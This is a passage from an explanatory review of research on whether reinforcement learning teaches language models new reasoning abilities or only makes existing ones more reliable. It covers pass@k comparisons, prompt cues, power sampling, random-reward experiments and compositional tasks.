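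Their remedy is to let the model act, keep its action in the context, and train it towards what an expert would do next. Learning from the results of its own actions also corrects the false certainty. If the model opens boxes at random and trains on records of what it found, half of the records will show a frog, so even ordinary next-token loss will teach it the right probability. RL can teach it to check a guess before relying on it, if checking improves the score. But the correction has to come from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its own text without outside feedback only confirms its delusions.

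### What a model can learn by watching

Imitation can still teach a model to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent entirely on records of an expert's actions. In each record, the expert changed five variables one at a time to see which affected which, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. In these records, variable D never affected variable E.

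The researchers then let the agent act in new systems where D had the strongest effect on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the link and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its actions matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had given the highest value. In another test, where five of ten variables mattered, the agent chose the right experiments for combinations of variables it had never seen tested together.

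Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. The model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object to choose. After four worked examples covering two of these properties, it could handle cases that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

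These successes are compatible with the self-delusion result. Lampinen and colleagues' expert did not know the answer at the start, and the records included the experiments that revealed it. The agent could therefore copy the whole process without treating its own actions as if they came from hidden knowledge. This suggests that a model learns more about acting from accounts of people finding something out, such as debugging logs and scientific papers, than from conclusions alone. However, the systems in these experiments were small and simple, and Lampinen and colleagues expect models to develop more reliable strategies if they also train by acting.

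### Open problems in mathematics

An open problem is a better test than an Olympiad of whether a model can go beyond its human sources, because the people who set Olympiad problems already know how to solve them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* mentions an open problem that AI has solved, the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The AI found a way to apply an idea from a different subfield.

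At least in mathematics, then, a finished system can go beyond its examples. This does not refute Sutton, who told Patel that mathematics was different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof. It also does not show which stage of training made the solution possible.

Pre-training could have supplied both the idea and the connection, much as Abreu and colleagues' model could combine facts from different writers. RL could have trained the model to keep following a long argument and correct it. A proof checker also lets researchers discard any number of failed attempts, so even a model that rarely succeeds might eventually find a proof. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare models before and after RL, with the same checker and the same number of attempts.

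## Evidence that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, the base model should solve the same problems when it gets enough tries. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries. When a model solves a problem with probability p on each try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, its pass@256 on that problem is about 92 per cent. Pass@k with a large k therefore distinguishes such a problem from one the model can never solve, while ordinary accuracy (pass@1) is almost the same for both.

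### Base models with more tries

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other developers had trained with RLVR on mathematics. On six mathematics tests, the RL models did better when given few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva test than its RL version.

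Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives its scores in per cent.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
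| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls if RL makes the model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, and RL changes these rates to 95 and 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy rises from 20.5 to 47.6 per cent, but average pass@256 drops from 96 to 61 per cent. On Minerva, RL increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

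The two models also solved largely the same problems. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the RL version solved one problem that the base model didn't and failed to solve four that the base model did.

Base models do not win on every benchmark at large k, however. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six RL algorithms, all six scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their training runs were also short, and they leave open whether much longer RL would overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts their conclusion for standard RLVR but argues that a different training schedule can get past the limit.

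A model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts stayed well above its base model at every k. By this test, imitating a stronger model added abilities and RL did not, even though the imitation used the same loss as pre-training. This counts against the view that rewards set the later stages apart.

### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@256 of about 23 per cent. With the 1,024 tries per problem that Yue and colleagues used for AIME, it would answer about 19 of the 30 problems correctly on average, as many as the RL model did. Language models do not guess uniformly, and they often repeat wrong answers, so random guessing is only a rough guide to how much luck contributes. Still, a correct answer among a thousand tries is poor evidence that the model can solve the problem.

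Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions because of this risk. They first removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess, then checked the solutions to those that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had solved seven such problems, of which five had at least one sound solution, one was unclear, and one had none. The RL model had solved six, of which four had a sound solution.

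Even a hand-checked solution can reach the right answer by luck. One problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution as an example of correct reasoning. The solution sets up the right equation after two false starts. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the model gets the right answer, 73.

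Coding problems provide better evidence, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. Base models also overtook RL models on these problems, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes multiple-choice questions from its comparison because models can guess the answers, though its trained model stays ahead of the base model on AIME at every k up to 128.

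*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proves that pass@k is a weighted average over levels of reliability, and that the weight moves towards zero reliability as k grows. At k = 256, half the weight falls on success rates below 0.27 per cent. The paper proposes counting the problems a model solves in at least a given share of its tries. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, a Qwen model solved 14.9 per cent of problems at least one time in five before RL and 22.7 per cent after RL with GRPO. It solved 1.1 per cent at least four times in five before RL and 12.0 per cent after.

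This is a better measure of how useful a model is, but it cannot show where the ability came from. Both sides agree that RL makes models more reliable, so the RL model will score higher on a measure of reliability whichever side is right.

### Format and arithmetic

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

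These problems were not hard for the original model. It got them wrong when it always took its most probable token, but when it sampled, it already solved them 23.5 per cent of the time on average, so success within 64 tries is unsurprising. The result is weak evidence about problems that a base model fails hundreds of times in a row.

In the main part of their study, Du and colleagues tracked changes inside a related model during 600 steps of RL. They trained their sparse autoencoder on the original model and all the RL checkpoints together, rather than on the original model alone as in Chopra's work, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas.

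The researchers then strengthened these features by hand in the original model, without any RL.

| | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original model, features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

RL here mostly trained the model to put its answer in the place the grading program checked. The share of correct answers regardless of format rose from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

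Longer training had a larger effect, with accuracy in any format reaching 40.8 per cent after another 2,000 steps, compared with 30.0 per cent for the original model in the same evaluation. Du and colleagues consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning. They ran the 64-sample test on a different model, so it is unclear whether this one could already produce the extra correct answers before training if sampled enough times.

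They also identified a set of features that the RL model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent. But holding the same features at a high level in the original model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain from RL. Setting features from outside could produce the formatting habit, but the arithmetic depended on something the model had to sustain as it wrote.

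Putting worked examples in the prompt also closes more of the gap between a base model and the RL model on easier problems. On grade-school problems, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost to the RL model's 76.0. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, compared with 61.4 after RL.

### Two words at the start

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, got similar effects without a worked example, by fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response and letting the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with RL. Starting with "Alright" and a comma raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter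 Qwen3 model from 72 to 87 per cent, about the same as its RL version.

The researchers found these cues without needing correct answers. They listed the 20 openings that each model was most likely to write, tried them on 30 training problems, and kept the one that led to the most agreement among the model's repeated answers.

This is stronger evidence than a high pass@256, because nobody has to pick the right answer out of hundreds. The same two tokens go in front of every solution, so they contain no information about any particular problem, and the ability to solve it must come from the base model's weights.

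RL seems to find the same cues. In Wang and colleagues' runs, it raised the cue's probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the base and RL models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that. When the Olmo base model continued an opening that the RL model had written, it was as accurate as the RL model.

"Okay" also made Olmo's responses longer, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length does not explain the gain in accuracy. Some other openings produced responses that were about twice as long but less accurate than those with no cue. "Okay" still improved accuracy when the researchers cut all responses to the same length.

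Wang and colleagues then looked for the source of the effect in Olmo's mid-training data, where "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of these data and repeated that part of the training. When responses had to start with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data solved 2.4 per cent of the MATH-500 problems. The model trained on the edited data solved 37.2 per cent, about the same as with "Okay", and still used "chicken" normally in other contexts.

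The cue "Okay" still helped even though the edited data no longer contained the word, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. To remove the effect, the researchers had to give the word another use. They replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay" in short question-and-answer texts. Accuracy with the cue then fell to 0.2 per cent, because the model wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given.

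The edit changed which word led into worked solutions, so the cue is arbitrary, but the model still had to have learned how to write the solutions. It learned at least part of this from next-token prediction on reasoning traces. The experiment therefore supports the view that the ability existed before RL, but not the view that it came from raw web text.

The effect also varies between models. Wang and colleagues found no useful cue for Llama 3.1 8B. They studied only RL applied directly to a base model, and they acknowledge that longer sequences of post-training may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

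### Borrowed tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the opening of a response matters less on harder problems. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, whose accuracy RL had raised from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. To find out where in a response the gain arose, they ran both models side by side, using the RL model's token whenever the two models' most probable next tokens differed and the base model's token everywhere else.

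| | Accuracy on AIME | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0 |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's own top choice where the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL model's token where the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% |

The RL model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens. Every combined response began with "Alright", so the opening accounts for some of the recovery, but the later tokens contributed more. In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the changes were ordinary wording choices. Only a tiny fraction were words such as "Wait", which people often associate with reasoning models. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's responses by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent.

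A borrowed token can carry information about what to do next, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model already had 96 per cent of the ability. Unlike "Okay", which is the same for every problem, a borrowed token comes from a network that has been through RL and takes both the problem and the solution so far as input. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the base model received roughly 250 such hints per response. A weak chess player who could ask a grandmaster for one move in 25 would also play much better, but that wouldn't show that the player had been that good all along.

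The third row of the table supports this caution. Choosing the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement helped only slightly, so the gain depended on which token the RL model chose. Substituting the RL model's tokens shows where the gain arises, but not that the base model could have produced it. It also doesn't show that the base model couldn't have, because the RL model's token may have been the base model's close second choice.

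Zhang and colleagues also found the usual pattern at large k. By k = 256, the RL model had lost its lead over the base model, and both solved about 61 per cent of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5 per cent. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the RL model is less likely to be. The RL model's choices evidently remain useful on some problems that it rarely solves alone, so its pass@256 understates what it learned. Zhang and colleagues add that this does not show that RL created solutions the base model could never reach.

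### Sharpening without training

If RL only makes a model's likely responses more likely, a sampling method should be able to do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and then rescales.

Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole solutions, while lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each. At a temperature of one quarter, the model chooses the second opening 84 per cent of the time, because its two solutions have a combined probability of 0.6. Power sampling with the equivalent exponent of 4 chooses the 0.4 solution 61 per cent of the time.

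No program can list every response, so Karan and Du approximate the target. Their program writes part of a response, picks a random earlier point, and rewrites the text from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are under the base model. This method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as percentages. HumanEval is a set of short coding tasks.

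| | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling nearly matched RL in mathematics and beat it in coding, though the RL model had trained only on mathematics. A low temperature alone accounts for more than three quarters of the gain on MATH-500. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues, whose baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, found a much smaller benefit. On MATH-500, power sampling raised their 4-billion-parameter model's score only from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while RL raised it to 84.4.

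On AIME, they found no consistent gain. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. Part of the problem may be how the idea was implemented. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, describe the original procedure as needing a lot of computation and being slow to reach its target, and report a version up to 12.6 times faster.

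But even with a better program, power sampling could replace RL only on problems where the base model already gives a right answer a higher probability than any wrong one. The base model seems to do this often on MATH-500 and much less often on AIME. In the earlier example, the two wrong answers had probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25, and the right one had 0.05. If each answer corresponds to one response, raising these to the fourth power gives the more probable wrong answer 98 per cent and the right one about 0.003 per cent. RL with a checker does the opposite, raising the probability of the right answer and lowering those of the wrong ones.

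### Random rewards

RL can improve a model's accuracy even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards cannot teach a model mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model already had.

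The cause of the gain from random rewards is still in dispute. The policy gradient from a random reward is zero on average, so the reward signal alone doesn't explain the gain. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far a changed probability can affect an update. Clipping acts unevenly and can amplify behaviours that are already common in the model's output, such as writing its reasoning in the style of computer code.

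Others suspect that the model was trained on the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60 per cent of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges both this explanation and the one based on GRPO's limit.

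Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several RL papers, including this one, understated how well the base models did before training. Karan and Du's results show how much this could matter, since lowering the temperature raised the same model's score on the same test by 19.4 points. Training that only made the model's output less varied could produce a gain of about that size.

The gains from random rewards are not general. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced them with Qwen but found that random rewards did little for Llama or made it worse. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

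*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens. The model's accuracy rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5. Leaving out the instruction gave a very different result, so the prompt seems to have brought out a way of working that some of the random updates then strengthened. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

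Given these experiments, a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward taught a model to reason. The experiments are less informative about what a correct reward can teach, because a model that improves under random rewards may improve further, and on harder problems, under correct ones.

### What "already had the ability" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model has an ability if it gives a correct answer any probability above zero. Every language model, even one with random weights, meets this condition for every problem. As Dragoi and colleagues point out, pass@k therefore reaches 100 per cent for any model if k is large enough.

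Limiting the number of tries makes the claim meaningful. Many base models solve problems within 256 tries that their RL versions solve in one, and on coding problems luck is an unlikely explanation. Such a base model can be used to solve problems if a program checks its answers, but a person who asks a question once without such a program gets a right answer 1 per cent of the time and can't tell whether the answer is right.

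A stricter condition is that a short prompt with no information about the problem makes the model reliable. This is closest to how people judge each other's abilities. We say someone can do long division even if they need a reminder to write out the steps. Olmo meets this condition on many MATH-500 problems. If Olmo could already reason before RL, it learned to do so from next-token training. That counts against Piper's view that the later stages deserve most of the credit, and even more against Harper's view that such models cannot think at all.

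A model can also be able to do each step of a task but almost never complete the whole task. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time, RL raises this to 95 per cent, and the work is checked only at the end. The base model already had the ability to do a single step. On a ten-step task, it succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, while the RL model succeeds 60 per cent of the time. At 20 steps, the base model's chance is about one in a million, so even 256 tries would almost never produce a success, but the RL model still succeeds more than a third of the time.

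## Evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities

To show that RL adds an ability, researchers need tasks that the base model fails no matter how many times they sample it. Mathematics benchmarks contain few such tasks, and outsiders rarely know whether similar problems were in the training text. Most of the positive evidence therefore comes from tasks researchers invented.

### Puzzles the base model never solved

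In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues cite *ProRL*'s results on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters as evidence for this view. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how RL found a new strategy.

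Their own experiment uses Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model had seen, and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, a program has to accept the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed every test puzzle in 128 attempts before RL and solved them all afterwards.

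Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress at first because no attempt succeeded, so the researchers began by rewarding the share of test cases each program passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when hardly any program could still pass every test, and they switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. At 768 programs per step, the model wrote about 346,000 programs in those 450 steps, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given RL about 35 successes to reinforce.

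For practical purposes, the model acquired an ability here, though it needed partial credit to start learning. Sun and colleagues also found a limit to the gains. On programs that simulate bouncing balls, RL models handled harder versions and new combinations of practised skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

### Composing made-up functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "aabc" into "cba".

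Training had two stages. In the first, the prompts gave Llama 3.1 8B each function's definition, and the model worked out the function's output on various strings. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to recall what each function did from its name. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the names, and different copies of the model trained on single functions or on pairs. The tests nested up to eight functions and used functions that the second stage had left out.

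| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by RL on pairs of functions also solved about 15 per cent of problems with four functions. Better execution of single steps cannot explain this. The model trained on single functions got about 90 per cent of single-function problems right, so if composing only meant doing one step after another, it should have solved about 81 per cent of pairs.

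On problems with five functions, a model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, its lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by SFT solved about 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. RL on strings, with no RL on Countdown, raised this to 35 per cent. A model that had not learned the basics failed completely.

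It is unclear what the starting model lacked. More than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the composition. It had just trained on about 116,000 answers that each concerned one function, which may have taught it to look at only one. If so, RL partly restored something that fine-tuning had suppressed. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise a related objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Llama's pre-training surely included many compositions of other kinds, so it is hard to distinguish learning to compose from amplifying a habit the model already had.

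The comparison with SFT is also limited, because the SFT model was trained on its own correct solutions and not on an expert's. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained by SFT on composed examples scored 10.5 per cent in the setting furthest from its training. A copy that learned the separate skills by SFT and then had RL scored 36.9 per cent. SFT on composed examples did better in the more familiar settings.

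### Shortcuts in a known grammar

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the doubt about pre-training by training a small transformer from scratch on strings of symbols and rules for rewriting them. One rule might contract "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". The pre-training text applied one rule at a time. In the RL task, the model had to contract a long string to a single target symbol, and it earned a reward of 1 if its steps were in the right format and ended with that symbol.

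Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more than that. The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

The RL model did so by merging steps. With the two rules above, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a", and the model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a". Early in training, its successful solutions mostly used single rules. After about 12,500 iterations, merged steps became more common than single rules, and the model increasingly reused merged steps it had already found. The reward did not depend on whether intermediate steps were valid, but the researchers could check them because they knew every rule.

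The team also trained a copy by SFT on its own successful responses. It improved faster at first and then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to the failures that SFT discards. Suppose GRPO samples G responses, of which n succeed. If a shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, the update pushes it up or down according to the sign of

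$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

A shortcut that appears in 3 of 4 successes and 11 of 12 failures therefore becomes less likely, even though most successes contain it.

This explanation is incomplete, because SFT on the successes would also lower the model's use of that shortcut on average, from 88 per cent (14 of 16 responses) towards 75 per cent. The gap more probably comes from noise. SFT trains on only a few sampled successes, so it also reinforces features that appear in them by chance, and it doesn't use failures, which could correct for this.

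Pre-training still determined whether RL worked. RL never reliably learned to shorten reductions by merging steps when contractions rarely followed one another in the pre-training text. Making contractions more common overall did not help unless they also followed one another more often.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. SFT first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the length limit and hardly any that did not, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. It also correctly simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to "X" in 7 of 9 circuits, although neither SFT nor RL had demonstrated or required that step. The problems in both experiments are hard because of the length limit, so RL added a shorter method for a kind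 of problem the model could already solve slowly.

### Room to improve and tasks within reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, the easiest with 7 to 10 operations and the hardest with 17 to 20. A solution counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky answers.

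RL improved single-attempt accuracy on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but it never improved pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on problems in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model scored near zero. These gains reached 42 percentage points but disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard.

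The result for 15 to 20 operations matters most because the base model solved almost none of those problems and RL had not trained on them. On the shorter problems used for RL, the base model already had some successes to amplify.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL can transfer a skill to a new subject, such as from animals in zoos to teachers in schools. RL on both subjects failed to produce the transfer when pre-training data included no examples from the new subject, or only 0.1 per cent. When 1 per cent of the data came from the new subject, all of it simple two-operation problems, the model could learn through RL to solve problems with up to 20 operations in that subject.

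Another experiment in the same paper divided a fixed amount of compute between RL and further next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mostly next-token training with a little RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on that range, while a larger share of RL did better on longer problems. The two kinds of training thus had different strengths even with the same range of problems and the same budget, but combining them gave the best results.

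### Tool use

Sampling a model many times cannot make up for information it has no way to get. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model with a search tool has to learn the director's name before it can search for the nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of tool use. With no tool use, this is ordinary pass@k.

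They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions, either by RL with a reward for the right answer or by SFT on expert search records. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where search was available.

| | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
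| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the original model scored slightly higher on a single attempt, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5 for the RL model. The RL model moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics.

The numbers are small, however. The RL model gained five of these questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. On the mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. The difference between RL and SFT is harder to attribute to chance, because RL solved nine questions that SFT missed, while SFT solved only one that RL missed.

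Zhai and colleagues attribute that contrast to the learning signal, since both methods used the same questions. But the SFT model trained on searches from another source, while the RL model trained on its own. The SFT model's searches also became much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, it produced about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the RL model. SFT on the model's own successful searches might have avoided this narrowing.

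The paper concludes both that RL expands what the model can do and that it only reweights strategies the model already had. Both can be true if the model gets only 64 attempts at each question. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a question from 0.5 to 3 per cent per attempt. The chance of solving it within 64 attempts then rises from 27 to 86 per cent, so the question will probably go from unsolved to solved without any new strategy. Under the paper's formal definition of the boundary, which allows unlimited attempts, the model could solve the question both before and after RL.

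### Amplification, composition and missing parts

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring, before RL begins, how often the model already produces a complete correct solution and how well it performs each part of the task when asked for that part alone. If it can do both, RL should amplify existing solutions, as with the 29 grade-school problems that Du and colleagues studied. If it can do the parts but almost never the whole, its difficulty is in combining them. If it can't do one of the parts, RL has little to reinforce, and the model may need further supervised training to learn that part.

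Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens digit. Applying F and then G to 70412 gives 04127 and then 34127. Qu first used SFT to train models on F alone or on both operations, then trained some of them on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. All the models then received the same RL on sequences of two to four operations. The table gives pass@64 percentages on new problems before and after RL.

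| SFT before RL | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

Both Qwen models performed F and G almost perfectly but gained nothing from RL, so knowing the parts was not enough. Gemma did gain, apparently because it could already solve a few of the training problems occasionally. According to its logs, before RL it had solved 6 of 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each, a success rate that could be as low as one in about 21,000 attempts.

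Measuring the parts separately was less informative than Qu expected. The models that had seen G only inside mixed examples scored about zero when asked to perform G alone, yet RL helped them considerably. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that this second measure predicts anything that the frequency of complete solutions does not. The three categories are useful for diagnosis, but in these results RL's success depended mainly on whether it had any complete solutions to reinforce.

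He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar asymmetry with standard data structures such as lists and search trees. In one task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, counting from zero, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. RL on single operations improved performance on those operations but did not reliably help with sequences of them, while RL on sequences improved both.

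They attribute this partly to compounding errors and partly to gaps in the training, since a sequence can lead to situations that rarely or never came up in practice on single operations. When new tasks required skills the training had not covered, even RL on sequences gave only modest gains.

Other results show that the effect of RL depends heavily on what the model has learned beforehand. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills usually failed to carry over to problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues suggest that those models had no incentive to combine skills, since their training contained no problems that required it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five algebra problems gave no improvement unless SFT had included some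 two-part chains, although the model could solve the individual problems. With those examples, RL extended the skill to the longer chains.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same dependence for compositions of four string functions. RL alone stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. Supervised training in composing the functions brought a model to about 40 per cent, and RL then raised it to about 50, using half as many training tokens in all.

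### Small models and invented tasks

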